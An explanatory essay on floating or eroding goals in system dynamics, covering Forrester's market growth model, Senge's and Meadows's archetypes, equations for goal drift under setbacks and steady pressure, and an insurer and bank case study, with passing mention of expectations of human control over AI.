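# Floating goals: how standards that follow past performance erode, and how fast expectations of human control over AI could fall

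## What is a floating goal, and where does the idea come from?

In system dynamics, a floating goal is a standard that moves toward recent performance. If a clinic aims to see every patient within an hour but takes two for some years, it may come to treat two hours as normal and plan its staffing around that, without anyone having decided to lower the standard. When a standard slips and performance then slips too, writers on management call the pattern eroding, drifting or sliding goals. It can happen to any standard that people base on recent results, including the share of decisions they expect to make themselves once machines can make them.

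Performance here means the actual condition that a goal is about, such as how many minutes a bank's staff spend on each customer. The goal, or standard, is the level of performance that people consider right or normal and try to reach. The gap is the goal minus the performance, and it gives people a reason to act.

System dynamics is a way of studying companies, cities and other social systems. The modeller describes how the parts affect one another over time and uses a computer to work out what follows. Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, credits its creation to Jay Forrester at MIT in the 1950s. Forrester had come from electrical engineering. During the Second World War, as he recalled in McKinsey Quarterly, he worked on servomechanisms for radar antennae and gun mounts. A servomechanism compares where the antenna points with where it should point and drives a motor until the difference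 is gone. It already has a goal, a gap and a correction, but its goal does not follow the antenna's position. If a gun mount's goal followed its position, the mount would come to rest wherever the wind had pushed it.

### Fixed goals and floating ones

Donella Meadows's 2008 textbook *Thinking in Systems* uses a thermostat set at 18°C as its example of an absolute, or fixed, goal. If a window blows open and the room cools to 15°C, the heating comes on and eventually brings the room back to 18°C. The setting stays the same however long the cold spell lasts.

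Now suppose that a class's pass mark is the previous year's average score, and that most pupils study about as hard as they must to pass. The average has been 60 for years (the numbers are invented). Then influenza closes the school for a month and the average drops to 54, so the next year's pass mark is 54. The pupils study to reach that mark and score roughly 54. Unlike the room after its cold spell, the class does not recover once the influenza is over, because the pass mark depends only on the previous year's average. The second year's pupils may be just as able as those before the outbreak, and just as diligent about meeting the standard they are given.

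The example is extreme because the pass mark depends only on last year's results. Most real standards also depend on other things, such as a law, a competitor, a textbook, or what customers will tolerate. How much of the goal comes from these other sources will matter a great deal.

### Stocks, loops and anchors

A few concepts from system dynamics make it possible to say more exactly what went wrong in the class.

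A stock is anything that accumulates, and a flow is what fills or drains it. *Molecules of Structure* (Hines, 2004), a catalogue of small structures that modellers combine into larger ones, starts with a bathtub, where the water level is the stock, the tap is the inflow and the drain is the outflow. A workforce is also a stock, with hiring as its inflow and departures as its outflow. In a floating-goal model, the goal is a stock, so it carries over from one day to the next and changes only as fast as its inflow and outflow allow.

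How fast a stock changes depends on its time constant. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and has a time constant of ten minutes. The outflow at any moment is the content divided by the time constant, so it begins at 10 litres a minute. The outflow shrinks as the tank empties, so about 37 litres remain after ten minutes, whereas at the initial rate the tank would be empty by then. Hines's rules of thumb are that half the content is gone after about 70 per cent of one time constant, and practically all of it after three.

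Exponential smoothing applies the same arithmetic to a belief. In each period, a person moves the belief a fixed fraction of the way from its old value to the latest observation. A commuter is used to a journey of 30 minutes, and roadworks stretch it to 40. If the commuter's idea of a normal journey moves a fifth of the way toward 40 each week, it rises to 32 minutes after one week, 33.6 after two, and just under 35 after three. After two months it is above 38. The gap shrinks in the same way as the water drained, so Hines describes a draining stock as a smoothing process with a target of zero.

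A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to its starting point. A balancing loop counteracts a change. When a room cools, for example, the heating comes on and warms it again. A reinforcing loop adds to a change, whether up or down. Salespeople bring in revenue, which pays for more salespeople, who bring in more revenue. When sales fall, the company can pay fewer salespeople, and sales fall further.

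The remaining concept, anchoring and adjustment, is a heuristic from psychology that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. When people judge an unfamiliar quantity, they tend to start from a value at hand, the anchor, and adjust it, usually by too little. In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among subjects for whom the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent among those for whom it stopped at 65.

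If an arbitrary number on a wheel can pull an estimate that far, last year's result can presumably pull this year's target. A manager who has to set an acceptable error rate will probably start from last year's rate. This inference is plausible but unproven, because the subjects in the experiment were estimating a fact they did not know, while a standard is something that people hold themselves and others to. Modellers have still adopted the idea freely. Hines's catalogue has an entry for "sea anchor and adjustment". A sea anchor is a drag in the water that slows a boat's drift without holding it to the bottom, and past performance slows the drift of a goal in the same way, without fixing it in place.

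### A delivery delay that became normal

Forrester put a floating goal into a model of a company in his 1968 paper "Market Growth as Influenced by Capital Investment". He wanted to explain why a firm with a good product and an unlimited market might stop growing. Hines credits David Packer, who worked with Forrester, with creating the model. O'Reilly's *A Conceptual Model of Market Growth and Capital Investment* traces the model to Forrester's experience advising young technology firms around Boston. Morecroft, who restated the model's equations and ran it again, traces it more narrowly in *System Dynamics* (1981) to a case study of one electronics manufacturer and its senior managers' beliefs about how they steered the company's growth.

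The company sells through its own sales force. A fixed share of revenue goes to marketing, so more sales pay for more salespeople, who sell more. This is the reinforcing loop from above. Orders that the factory has not yet filled pile up in a backlog. The delivery delay, the time a customer has to wait, is the backlog divided by the rate at which the factory fills orders. When the delay grows, customers order less.

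The outcome then depends on whether the company builds enough capacity. Its managers order new capacity when the delivery delay they observe is longer than the delay they regard as acceptable. They do not forecast demand. Membrillo, Ritchie-Dunham and Garcia Madrid, in *Applying System-Wide Discovery Analysis to the Market Growth model*, quote Forrester's reason for this rule: the size of the backlog and the length of the wait are among the most persuasive signs that capacity is short.

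The acceptable delay is where the goal floats. It has two ingredients. One is a delay that management has fixed, which is an external standard in the sense that it does not depend on past performance; call it E. The other is the company's traditional delay, T, which is an exponentially smoothed record of the delays it has actually had. With w for the weight on the fixed standard, the goal is

G = wE + (1 − w)T.

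If w is 1 the company has a thermostat. If w is 0 it has the class with the drifting pass mark. (Since a long delay is a bad one, this goal erodes by going up.)

Morecroft's program listing shows how strongly tradition weakens the pressure to build. Each month the company orders new capacity according to the ratio of observed delay to goal: 7 per cent of existing capacity at a ratio of 2, 2 per cent at 1.5, and nothing at 1. These figures are assumptions of the model, not measurements of any firm. Suppose customers are waiting four months and the goal is two. The ratio is 2, so the company orders 7 per cent a month. If the goal drifts to three months while customers still wait four, the ratio falls to 1.33 and orders fall to about 1.3 per cent a month, by interpolation. If the goal reaches four months, orders stop, even though customers are waiting as long as before.

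The listing gives the tradition a time constant of twelve months, so the goal can shift quickly. If the goal consisted of tradition alone, started at two months and faced a steady delay of four months, it would take a little over eight months to reach three. By then, about four fifths of the original pressure to expand would be gone.

The customers, meanwhile, have no such tradition. Their response in the model is a fixed curve, so a four-month wait puts them off as much in the fifth year as in the first. This seems to me​

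rit more attention than it usually gets, because the harm comes from the difference between the two parties. The company gets used to the delay and stops treating it as a problem. The customers do not get used to it, and buy less. Fewer orders mean less revenue, less revenue means fewer salespeople, and the backlog stops growing because demand has shrunk to fit the factory.

Morecroft ran the parts of the model separately before he joined them. With unlimited capacity, the sales force and orders grew exponentially for all 80 months. He then cut off the sales loop, fixed the delay goal at two months, and raised orders by half in the tenth month. By month 24 the factory was filling orders at the new rate, and the delay gradually returned to its earlier level. Each policy worked as intended on its own. Then he joined the parts and let the delay goal depend on tradition alone. Customers were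 waiting four months at the start, twice the initial goal. Capacity grew for eighteen months, but then growth faltered and both capacity and the sales force declined, even though the market could have absorbed any amount of the product.

The floating goal may not be the only cause of this decline, because Morecroft had also given the managers a bias against expansion. They subtract 0.3 from the ratio before they respond to it. His paper has no run with the floating goal and without the bias, but the equations suggest what each contributes. Once tradition has caught up with the actual delay, the ratio is 1. Managers without the bias would then order no capacity, and the company would neither grow nor shrink. The bias makes managers respond as if the ratio were 0.7, and at that value the factory shrinks in the model. The floating goal by itself therefore explains stagnation better than decline.

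Morecroft uses Herbert Simon's principle of bounded rationality to explain why sensible managers would follow such a rule. The principle holds that the mind's capacity is very small compared with the problems it has to solve. People therefore rely on information that is close at hand and fairly certain, such as a company's own delivery record. A forecast of demand two years ahead is harder to get and less certain, and a survey of how long customers are willing to wait costs money. So managers rely on tradition when they don't know what the right delay would be.

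### Two ways to close a gap

Forrester's floating goal is one part of a larger model of sales and investment. Peter Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), the management book that brought system dynamics to a wide readership, presented it as a separate pattern called "eroding goals". It is one of Senge's "archetypes", small arrangements of loops that occur in many different organisations. *Drifting Goals* (2016), a post by the simulation software maker isee systems, locates it in the book's second appendix. Membrillo and colleagues report that the market growth model as a whole belongs under a different archetype, "growth and underinvestment". Their simplified drawing of that archetype omits the traditional delay, which shows that a company can underinvest without a floating goal.

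The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* describes the archetype as two balancing loops, both driven by the gap between a goal and the current state of affairs. In one loop, the gap leads to corrective action, which improves performance and closes the gap. In the other, the gap creates pressure to lower the goal, and lowering it closes the gap just as well.

Corrective action takes anything from minutes to years to have an effect, while lowering the goal closes the gap at once. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* lists other drawbacks of corrective action: it takes effort and money, it may not work, and it requires admitting that something is wrong, after which people start looking for someone to blame. Lowering the goal has none of these drawbacks at first. For this reason, isee systems treats eroding goals as a special case of another of Senge's archetypes, "shifting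 the burden", in which a quick remedy for the symptom removes the pressure to deal with the cause.

*Systems Archetypes as Structural Pattern Templates* (Kim and Lannon, 1995) describes the pattern simply as two balancing processes that let the goal drift until a crisis draws attention to it. But a reinforcing path also runs through both loops in a figure of eight, so that one fall in performance leads to another. When performance slips, the gap between performance and the goal widens, which adds to the pressure on the goal, and the goal comes down. The gap is then smaller, so people do less to close it, and performance ends up lower than it would have been if the goal had stayed the same. That lower performance then puts pressure on the goal again.

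Although the loop is reinforcing, a single slip in performance lowers the goal only so far. If nothing else disturbs performance, the goal falls while corrective action raises performance, until the two meet at a level in between that depends on how fast each moves. The decline continues only if something keeps pushing performance down or keeps biasing the goal downward.

One source of continuing pressure on a goal is another goal. Goals drift more often when people pursue several objectives at once, according to The Systems Thinker (1999), which gives the example of a project team with a rigid deadline. The team cuts a corner on quality to finish on time, then cuts it again the next time it is short of time, because that worked before. Eventually this becomes normal practice, and the quality standard has fallen while the deadline has stayed fixed.

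The American federal deficit was a favourite example around 1990. In a newspaper column, Meadows (1991) recalled a time when a deficit of $100 billion would have been shameful enough to bring down an administration. Later it took $200 billion to alarm the press, and by 1991 more than $300 billion drew hardly any comment. Her figures are not adjusted for inflation or the size of the economy, so they illustrate the idea but do not measure it. Congress had tried to stop the standard from following performance by passing the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law, which fixed deficit targets and prescribed automatic cuts if the government missed them. But in July 1990, according to The Systems Thinker, Senator Rudman himself suggested that the targets might change if the change came with a major deficit reduction. A fixed standard can start to float again if the people under pressure to meet it also have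 the power to rewrite it.

### Bad news, good news and the upward case

Meadows calls the archetype "drift to low performance". Her account in *Thinking in Systems* adds a distinction that Senge's loops lack, between the actual state of a system and the state that people perceive. People compare the goal with the perceived state, and the perceived state also moves the goal. She holds that perception is skewed: "The actor tends to believe bad news more than good news." People remember the worst results and dismiss the best as flukes.

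A floating goal can fall without any outside shock if people discount good results. Suppose a restaurant kitchen's weekly hygiene scores range from 76 to 84, with an average of 80. If the staff see the record as it is, they take 80 as normal and work to it, so the standard stays at 80 unless something outside pushes it. If they discount the good weeks, they might take 78 as normal and work to that instead. The scores then range from 74 to 82, the staff discount the good weeks again, and 76 becomes normal. The standard drops two points each round. Meadows offers this bias as an observation about people, without a study to support it, so how common and how strong it is remain to be shown.

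Managers can also overestimate performance. In a simulated software project that isee systems describes, the product looks finished in month 33 and the company ships it, but only 80 per cent of the work is sound. The rest contains undiscovered errors. The managers see no gap between performance and the goal, so neither loop responds until customers start to complain.

Customers' expectations can also float, although they don't in Forrester's model. The same post includes a simulation in which a sales department with impossible targets cuts its prices to close deals sooner. The price settles below its normal level. Buyers eventually come to see the low price as the fair price, and a price cut no longer speeds up sales.

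Meadows points out that the same structure can raise performance if people take their best results as the standard and treat their worst as a passing setback. She went from jogging six miles to four, then two, then none, because she set her expectations by her bad days. Had she set them by her good days, she writes, she might be running marathons. Industrial quality programmes such as kaizen, the Japanese practice of continuous small improvements, rely on raising the standard in this way. Each time a team meets its standard, it sets a higher one, which gives it a new gap to close. Customers come to expect the better product, which helps keep the standard high. Presumably performance stops rising when the work reaches a physical limit or the staff are exhausted.

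Meadows therefore recommends two remedies. The first is to keep the standard absolute regardless of performance, so that the goal no longer floats. The second is to let the goal float but tie it to the best past performance. This second remedy is more ambitious and perhaps more fragile, since it depends on people continuing to regard an exceptional result as normal.

John Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) uses the name "floating goals", which covers goals that move up or down, whereas Senge's and Meadows's names describe a misfortune. Sterman treats the structure as one of the ordinary building blocks for modelling decisions. The state of the system moves toward the desired state, while the desired state moves toward the actual one. This doesn't have to produce a bad result. A company that lowers an absurd sales target after a year of evidence is also adjusting its goal to its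 performance. Distinguishing such a legitimate revision from erosion requires a judgement about what the goal is for.

### What the diagram leaves open

It is easy to see this archetype where it doesn't apply, because performance can fall without any goal eroding. The Systems Thinker suggests that drifting performance figures are usually a quick clue that goals are drifting, but a story in Meadows's 1991 column shows how the two can differ. A car repair shop is so good that customers flock to it. The waits lengthen, the owners hurriedly hire mechanics without training them properly, and the work gets worse until the shop is no better than its competitors and the extra customers leave. Meadows tells this as a drift to low performance, but nobody's standard need have slipped. The owners may have wanted excellent repairs throughout and simply had too many cars. To establish that a goal has eroded,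 someone has to observe the goal separately from the performance.

Nearly everyone who writes about drifting goals tells the story of the frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in water that warms slowly until it boils. Meadows says she does not know whether the story is true, and The Systems Thinker's *Keeping Performance up to Speed* notes that scientists have questioned it. The story illustrates the hypothesis that people correct a sudden drop but fail to notice a slow one. That hypothesis may well be right, but it is an addition to the two loops, which contain no threshold below which people fail to notice a gap.

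The arrows show that a goal can erode, because performance influences the goal and the goal influences effort, but they don't show whether it will. When several influences act on a goal at once, such as competitors, customers and internal pressure, The Systems Thinker says that their relative strength determines whether it drifts up, drifts down or oscillates. The arrows don't show how strong each influence is or how fast it acts. For example, two companies with Forrester's structure would have the same diagram even if one updated its tradition with a time constant of twelve months and the other with a time constant of ten years. Suppose neither has an external standard, both start with a goal of two months, and their customers wait four months throughout the first year because new factories take that long to build. By the end of that year, the first company regards about 3.3 months as normal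 and, on Morecroft's assumed figures, is ordering new capacity at a little under 1 per cent a month. The second still regards 2.2 months as normal and is ordering at more than 5 per cent a month.

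## What sets how fast and how far a floating goal falls?

Calculating how fast a goal drifts and where it ends up requires numbers for the arrows in the diagram. The basic equations below are standard in system dynamics. The solutions and worked figures are original algebra on invented values, except where a source is named.

Let S be performance and G the goal, on a scale where higher is better. People act on the gap between them, and the larger the gap, the harder they work to close it:

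dS/dt = (G − S)/τ_S

The left side is the rate at which performance changes. The correction time, τ_S, is the time constant with which action brings performance toward the goal. Barlas and Yasarcan, in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, call this the most typical way to represent improvement. A floating goal has a matching equation:

dG/dt = (S − G)/τ_G

Here τ_G, the goal adjustment time, is the time constant with which the goal moves toward performance.

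The second equation assumes that people revise a goal in proportion to how far they have missed it. This simplifies the algebra but may not be true. The assumption has some support in psychology. In an older model of how people pursue goals, "Test-Operate-Test-Exit", they can change their pace but not the goal. Researchers at HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, revised the model so that people also change the goal, and change it more when the discrepancy is larger (HKUST, 2012). This is a weaker claim than proportionality, since it would also hold if people ignored small misses and overreacted to big ones, so the equation is best taken as a first approximation.

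### One setback

Suppose performance has dropped to 60 while the goal is still 100, the correction time is 6 months, and the goal adjustment time is 18 months. At first the gap is 40, so performance rises at 40/6, or 6.7 points a month, and the goal falls at 40/18, or 2.2 points a month. Both slow as the gap shrinks, but performance always moves three times as fast as the goal. It therefore covers three quarters of the original gap, and the two meet at 90.

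In general, they meet at

(τ_S·S₀ + τ_G·G₀)/(τ_S + τ_G),

where S₀ and G₀ are the starting values. If people adjust the goal with a time constant of 2 months instead of 18, the goal does most of the moving and the meeting point is 70. The same setback and the same effort per point of gap now leave a permanent loss of 30 points instead of 10.

The two times affect where the goal and performance meet only through their ratio. An organisation that needs six years to correct a shortfall and adjusts its goal over eighteen years will also end at 90, just much later. Whether a standard adjusts slowly enough therefore depends on how quickly people can repair the performance. A goal adjustment time of five years seems safe for a restaurant kitchen, which can retrain its cooks in a month. In a profession that needs ten years to train a replacement, the same adjustment time means the goal falls by two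 thirds of the initial gap.

The MIT System Dynamics in Education Project's *Solutions to Assignment #9* (1998) applies the same model to a runner who can run one mile a day and wants to run three. With a fixed goal and a correction time of two weeks, the runner's ability climbs toward three miles. But the runner dislikes lagging behind, so lets the goal move toward current ability, with a time constant of four weeks. In the simulation, the runner reaches the goal sooner than with a fixed goal but ends up running less. The formula gives a meeting point of 2⅓ miles.

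In this model, the gap always closes faster with a floating goal than with a fixed one, because its time constant, τ_S·τ_G/(τ_S + τ_G), is shorter than the correction time τ_S. In the example with a gap of 40, the time constant is 6 months with a fixed goal, 4.5 months when τ_G is 18 months, and 1.5 months when τ_G is 2 months. Judging the recovery by how quickly the gap closes would be misleading, because the gap closes fastest when the goal falls furthest.

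The model assumes, generously, that people's effort can grow with the gap, however large the gap is. Barlas and Yasarcan add a ceiling on how much an organisation can improve per unit of time. If performance in the example can rise by at most 2 points a month, it rises at that rate for a little over eight months while the goal keeps falling, and performance and goal meet at about 85.5 instead of 90. With the ceiling, a large setback lowers the final goal by proportionally more than a small one does.

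A long memory usually protects a goal in this model, but only because the goal starts high. Barlas and Yasarcan simulate an improvement programme in which a longer memory makes the erosion worse. Performance begins at 100 on a scale whose ideal is 1,000. The participants accept management's goal at first, but their own goal soon moves toward the organisation's traditional performance, a smoothed average of past results with a time constant of 30 days. As performance climbs, this average lags behind it, so the participants' goal can sink below what they are already achieving. A longer memory increases the lag because it gives more weight to the poor performance from before the programme.

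### Steady pressure

A single setback costs the goal a fixed share of its size, τ_S/(τ_S + τ_G), which is a quarter when the times are 6 and 18 months. If a setback of 8 points arrives every four months, each one takes 2 points off the goal for good, and the goal falls by half a point a month on average. Many real pressures are more continuous than this. Caseloads grow, equipment wears out, and experienced staff leave. In the equations, a constant p represents the number of points that such a pressure takes off performance each month:

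dS/dt = (G − S)/τ_S − p

With a fixed goal, performance falls until the gap is large enough for the correction to offset the pressure, and then it levels off. That gap is the pressure times the correction time, p·τ_S. If the pressure is 2 points a month and the correction time is 6 months, performance settles 12 points below the goal.

The heated room in *Thinking in Systems* is under pressure of a similar kind, because heat leaks to the outside all the while. If its furnace gave out heat in proportion to the gap, the room would settle a little below the thermostat setting, where the furnace just replaces the heat that leaks. (The leak in the room weakens as the room cools, whereas p stays the same.)

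In one exercise from the MIT System Dynamics in Education Project, a botanical garden needs $1 million, and each quarter the city grants half of whatever is still missing. The garden project also pays its architects $10,000 a quarter to keep them available. Closing half the gap each quarter means a correction time of two quarters, so the formula gives a lasting shortfall of $20,000. The MIT project finds the same result. The fund stops growing at $980,000 because every further grant goes to the architects.

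A fully floating goal doesn't let performance settle, because the correction weakens as the goal sinks. After a few months goal and performance fall together at a constant rate of

p·τ_S/(τ_S + τ_G),

with a constant gap between them of p·τ_S·τ_G/(τ_S + τ_G). The table gives the results for a pressure of 2 points a month and a correction time of 6 months, with goal and performance both starting at 100.

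| Goal adjustment time | Lasting gap | Fall per month | Goal after two years | Performance after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 12 | 0 | 100 | 88 |
| 18 months | 9 | 0.5 | 90 | 81 |
| 6 months | 6 | 1 | 79 | 73 |
| 2 months | 3 | 1.5 | 66 | 63 |

In every row, the pressure takes away 2 points a month, and people win back one-sixth of the gap each month. With a gap of 12, they win back 2 points, which cancels the pressure. With a gap of 9, they win back 1.5 points, for a net loss of half a point a month. With a gap of 3, they win back only half a point, for a net loss of 1.5 points a month.

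Faster erosion therefore comes with a smaller visible gap between performance and target. Many organisations report performance as a percentage of target, which would make the organisation in the last row look best. After two years it is meeting about 95 per cent of its target, compared with 88 per cent for the organisation that kept its goal fixed, even though its performance is 25 points lower than that organisation's. Comparing performance with the goal from before the pressure began would reveal the difference.

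In the formula, the goal falls forever, which no real goal can do. Performance on most scales has a lower limit, and long before it is reached, customers leave, a regulator steps in, or the pressure eases. A better interpretation of the result is that nothing inside the two loops stops the fall.

The fall also depends a good deal on whether people allow for the pressure in advance, and nobody in this model does. Hines points out that a rule for maintaining a stock leaves a permanent error if it doesn't include replacing what flows out. A warehouse manager who orders only to close a shortfall, without also replacing what was sold, will always be short. For the garden, the MIT solutions similarly suggest working out the architects' fees beforehand and adding them to the amount needed. Barlas and Yasarcan build this remedy into their model, where managers estimate how much performance the organisation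 is losing and add that to their effort before they respond to the gap.

With that remedy, a steady loss does only temporary harm. If managers learn the size of the loss gradually, with a time constant of 12 months, and the goal adjustment time is 18 months, the pressure in the table lowers the goal by 6 points in total. The goal keeps falling only if people fail to recognise the pressure, lack the means to offset it, or always underestimate it because it keeps growing. Even with a fixed goal, performance falls if the pressure exceeds the most that people can improve in a month. Barlas and Yasarcan rule this out by setting the maximum loss below the capacity for improvement.

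### What an external standard changes

If an external standard E again has the weight w, the goal moves toward a mixture of that standard and recent performance:

dG/dt = (wE + (1 − w)S − G)/τ_G

Forrester's company used almost the same mixture, except that only the traditional part moved gradually. Once everything settles, tradition equals actual performance, so the two versions give the same result.

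The resting point follows in two steps. Performance can hold steady only if the correction offsets the pressure, so the gap has to be p·τ_S, or 12 points with the numbers above. And the goal can hold steady only if it equals its mixture, which lies a fraction w of the way up from performance to the external standard. So 12 points is a fraction w of the whole distance between performance and E. In symbols, performance settles at

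E − p·τ_S/w.

If the external standard, E, is 100 and people go entirely by it, the goal settles at 100 and performance at 88. If the standard has half the weight, the goal settles at 88 and performance at 76, and if it has a quarter, they settle at 64 and 52. The visible gap between goal and performance is 12 points in all three cases, so people can't tell from it how far the goal has slipped.

The goal adjustment time does not appear in the formula. With half the weight on the external standard, performance will settle at 76 whether people adjust their goal over two months or over ten years. The adjustment time sets how fast the goal falls, but how far it falls depends on the weight, the pressure and the correction time. Likewise, if we had evidence that people adjust their expectations of human control over AI slowly, we could infer little from that alone about where those expectations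 end up.

Each halving of the weight doubles the total loss. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 lowers performance by 12 points, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it by another 24. At a weight of 0.12 the formula puts performance at zero, so a standard that people mention but hardly use offers little protection against steady pressure. Halving the pressure, or halving the time it takes to correct a shortfall, has the same effect on the resting point as doubling the weight. A manager who can't persuade staff to take the official standard more seriously might still be able to hire enough people.

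When the pressure is zero, the formula gives E for any weight above zero. This is why performance recovers completely in Barlas and Yasarcan's run with a weight of one half. Once the managers in that run have learned how large the losses are, they compensate for them, and no net pressure remains.

A small weight on the external standard also makes performance approach its final level very slowly. The slowest part of the movement has a time constant of roughly (τ_S + τ_G)/w. With a correction time of 6 months, a goal adjustment time of 18 months and a weight of a quarter, the exact figure is 91 months, or more than seven years. If performance starts at 100, after two years it is 83 with a quarter of the weight on the external standard and 81 with none. An analyst with two years of data probably couldn't tell which of these organisations they were observing, especially if the figures were noisy.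 After ten years, performance is 63 and falling towards 52 with the partial standard, and 33 and still falling without it.

All of this assumes that E is independent of the organisation's past. A hospital that compares its waiting times with the regional average has an external standard only as long as the other hospitals' waiting times hold steady. If all the hospitals are under the same pressure and compare themselves with one another, the average worsens with them, and each hospital puts less weight on a fixed standard than it believes. For the region as a whole, that weight may be zero.

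### The sea anchor

In the equations so far, people respond to a gap measured in points. In Hines's "sea anchor and adjustment", pressures push people's judgement a certain percentage away from what they regard as normal. People start from that normal value, the anchor, and multiply it by one or more adjustments, each of which depends on a current pressure. An adjustment of 1 has no effect. The anchor then moves gradually toward the resulting value, so each compromise shifts the starting point for later judgements. Hines describes the process as people groping toward a proper quantity.

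Suppose a pressure holds performance 10 per cent below the anchor. If A is the anchor, performance is 0.9A, and the anchor changes at the rate

(0.9A − A)/τ_G = −0.1A/τ_G.

The anchor therefore decays exponentially at a rate of 0.1/τ_G. If the adjustment time is twelve months, the anchor loses about 9.5 per cent a year and halves in just under seven years. Nobody ever accepts a result more than 10 per cent below what they regard as normal at the time. A newcomer who compared performance with the current norm would find the same shortfall in the seventh year as in the first.

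The harm from a long period of pressure outlasts the pressure. When the pressure ends, the value returns at once to the anchor, but the anchor has moved in the meantime. Hines plots an upward case, in which a seller is under pressure to charge 10 per cent more than the underlying price, the one that seems fair. The underlying price rises from $9 to nearly $12, and when the pressure ends, the price drops only to the new underlying level. Similarly, in the downward case, five years of the 10 per cent pressure leave the anchor at about 61 per cent of its original value and performance at 55 per cent, so removing the pressure raises performance only to about 61 per cent.

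The decay rate depends on both the pressure and the adjustment time, and their separate effects can't be identified from a record of the anchor alone. A pressure of 10 per cent with an adjustment time of twelve months moves the anchor about as fast as a pressure of 5 per cent with six months. An observer also needs to know performance, because the distance between performance and the anchor shows how large the pressure is. Hines notes that a modeller has to tune both the time constant and the strength of the effects, and warns that very aggressive settings can make a price explode.

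If the anchor reaches zero, it stays there, because any percentage of zero is zero. Hines's catalogue therefore includes a protected version with a minimum anchor. In this version, the anchor moves toward the current value or the minimum, whichever is higher. If the anchor is a price, the minimum might be the cost of the product.

An external standard with a weight pulls on the goal all the time, whereas a minimum has no effect until the goal comes near it, so a goal with a minimum and a goal without one fall in the same way for years. The minimum also limits only how far the anchor falls, and performance can settle below it. If the minimum is 70 and the 10 per cent pressure continues, the anchor settles at 70 and performance at 63. A regulator who wants performance never to drop below 70 would have to set the minimum at about 78, or forbid performance below 70 directly.

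### Slow starts

With the simple, first-order smoothing used so far, a goal falls fastest immediately after performance drops. This seems wrong for many organisations. If waiting times at a clinic lengthen, staff have to notice the change and managers have to accept it as lasting before planners build it into the rota. Hines represents such a sequence as a chain of smoothing processes, each following the one before. Third-order smoothing has three, each with a third of the total time. Hines recommends the longer chain for situations in which people are slow to perceive a change at first but eventually recognise it fully.

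Suppose performance drops suddenly and stays down. After one third of the adjustment time, 72 per cent of the gap between the goal and performance remains under first-order smoothing and 92 per cent under third-order. After one full adjustment time, the figures are 37 and 42 per cent. After twice the adjustment time, 14 per cent remains under first-order smoothing but only 6 per cent under third-order.

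A slow start can therefore hide a rapid fall later. If performance drops from 100 to 60 and the adjustment time is 18 months, the goal under third-order smoothing loses only about 3 points in the first six months. At that pace it would lose just under 10 points by month 18, but the actual loss is 23. The goal falls fastest around the end of the first year, when early alarm about the standard may already seem exaggerated.

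Barlas and Yasarcan chose third-order smoothing so that erosion would not begin immediately and the goal would not react to temporary changes. It achieves the second aim less well than the first. If performance drops by 40 points for a single month and then recovers, a first-order goal with an adjustment time of 18 months falls by at most 2.2 points, reaching its lowest level at the end of that month. A third-order goal falls by at most 1.8 points, reaching its lowest level about a year later. Third-order smoothing mostly postpones the reaction, which could make it harder to trace the lower standard to its cause.

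The number of stages affects how much warning there is at the beginning, but it doesn't change the end results derived earlier. After a single setback, goal and performance still meet at the same point if every stage started at the old goal. Under steady pressure, they still fall at the same rate in the long run, because the goal lags behind a steady decline by the total adjustment time, however many stages share it.

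### Goals that fall more easily than they rise

So far, the goal has moved up as quickly as down. Meadows observed that people believe bad news more than good news, which suggests giving the goal two adjustment times, τ_down when performance is below the goal and τ_up when it is above. If τ_down is shorter, the goal can fall even if average performance stays the same.

Suppose performance spends half its time at A points above a steady mean and half at A points below it, and switches quickly compared with either adjustment time. The goal settles where its upward movement in the good periods cancels its downward movement in the bad ones. Its position relative to the mean is then

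A(τ_down − τ_up)/(τ_down + τ_up).

If the two times are equal, the goal settles at the mean. If the upward time, τ_up, is longer, the goal settles below the mean. For example, the restaurant kitchen's hygiene scores might alternate between 76 and 84, averaging 80. With adjustment times of 6 months downward and 18 months upward, the staff would come to regard 78 as normal. If the upward time were 54 months, they would settle at 76.8. As the upward time grows, the goal approaches 76, the lowest score, but cannot fall below it. When the upward time is longer than the downward time, wider swings in performance also lower the goal, even if the average stays the same.

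The exact formula assumes that good and bad periods are equally long and equally far from the mean. If performance is usually near its average and only rarely very poor, the result is different, though the goal still stays within the range of actual scores. Data are needed to estimate how much longer the upward time is, and researchers have tried to do this for a bank.

Asymmetry alone therefore produces only a bounded bias. The decline continues only if the lower goal also pulls performance down. Suppose the kitchen staff ease off whenever their average score is above the standard, with the same 6-month correction time as when they improve. Once the decline is steady, the standard is 0.8 points below the average score. In good weeks the score is then 4.8 points above the standard, which raises the standard by 4.8/18, or about 0.27 points a month. In bad weeks the score is 3.2 points below,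 which lowers the standard by 3.2/6, or about 0.53 points a month. Averaged over both, the standard falls by 0.13 points a month, or 1.6 points a year, and the average score falls at the same rate.

The kitchen's average score stays above its own standard throughout this decline, so a manager who looked only at averages would see a team slightly exceeding expectations while the food gets less safe. But this result depends on staff easing off when they are ahead of the standard, as they do in the equation dS/dt = (G − S)/τ_S, which corrects a surplus just like a shortfall. Staff who take pride in their work, or who have no reason to slow down, may keep averaging 80 whatever score they regard as acceptable, and then their standard stops falling at 78.

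## Has a real organisation's standard been seen to erode?

The best evidence comes from a NatWest lending centre in London. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, fitted a floating-goal model to a year of the centre's records. They took the standard to be the time that staff thought each order deserved. Nobody had recorded this, so they inferred it from the time that staff actually spent. They estimated that the standard fell with a time constant of a little over four months, and they could not detect any rise.

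### An insurer's fuzzy standards

The hypothesis behind the study came from an earlier project with a property and liability insurer. *Developing a Theory of Service Quality/Service Capacity Interaction* (Senge and Oliva, 1993) describes two kinds of standard in the insurer's claims offices. "Production standards", such as whether an office settled claims as fast as new ones came in, were easy to measure, and managers noticed at once when one slipped. "Fuzzy standards" covered how well adjusters investigated a claim, kept its file and oversaw any litigation. The vice president for claims remarked that in this business "there are lots of ways to look good without being good." Managers agreed that the fuzzy standards mattered, but they were usually unsure how well a given office was meeting them.

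The researchers and a team of the insurer's managers built a model and simulated a rise in incoming claims. In one run the office added adjusters, and in the other the adjusters worked less carefully. The production figures returned to normal in both runs, so a manager who watched only those figures could not have told which had happened.

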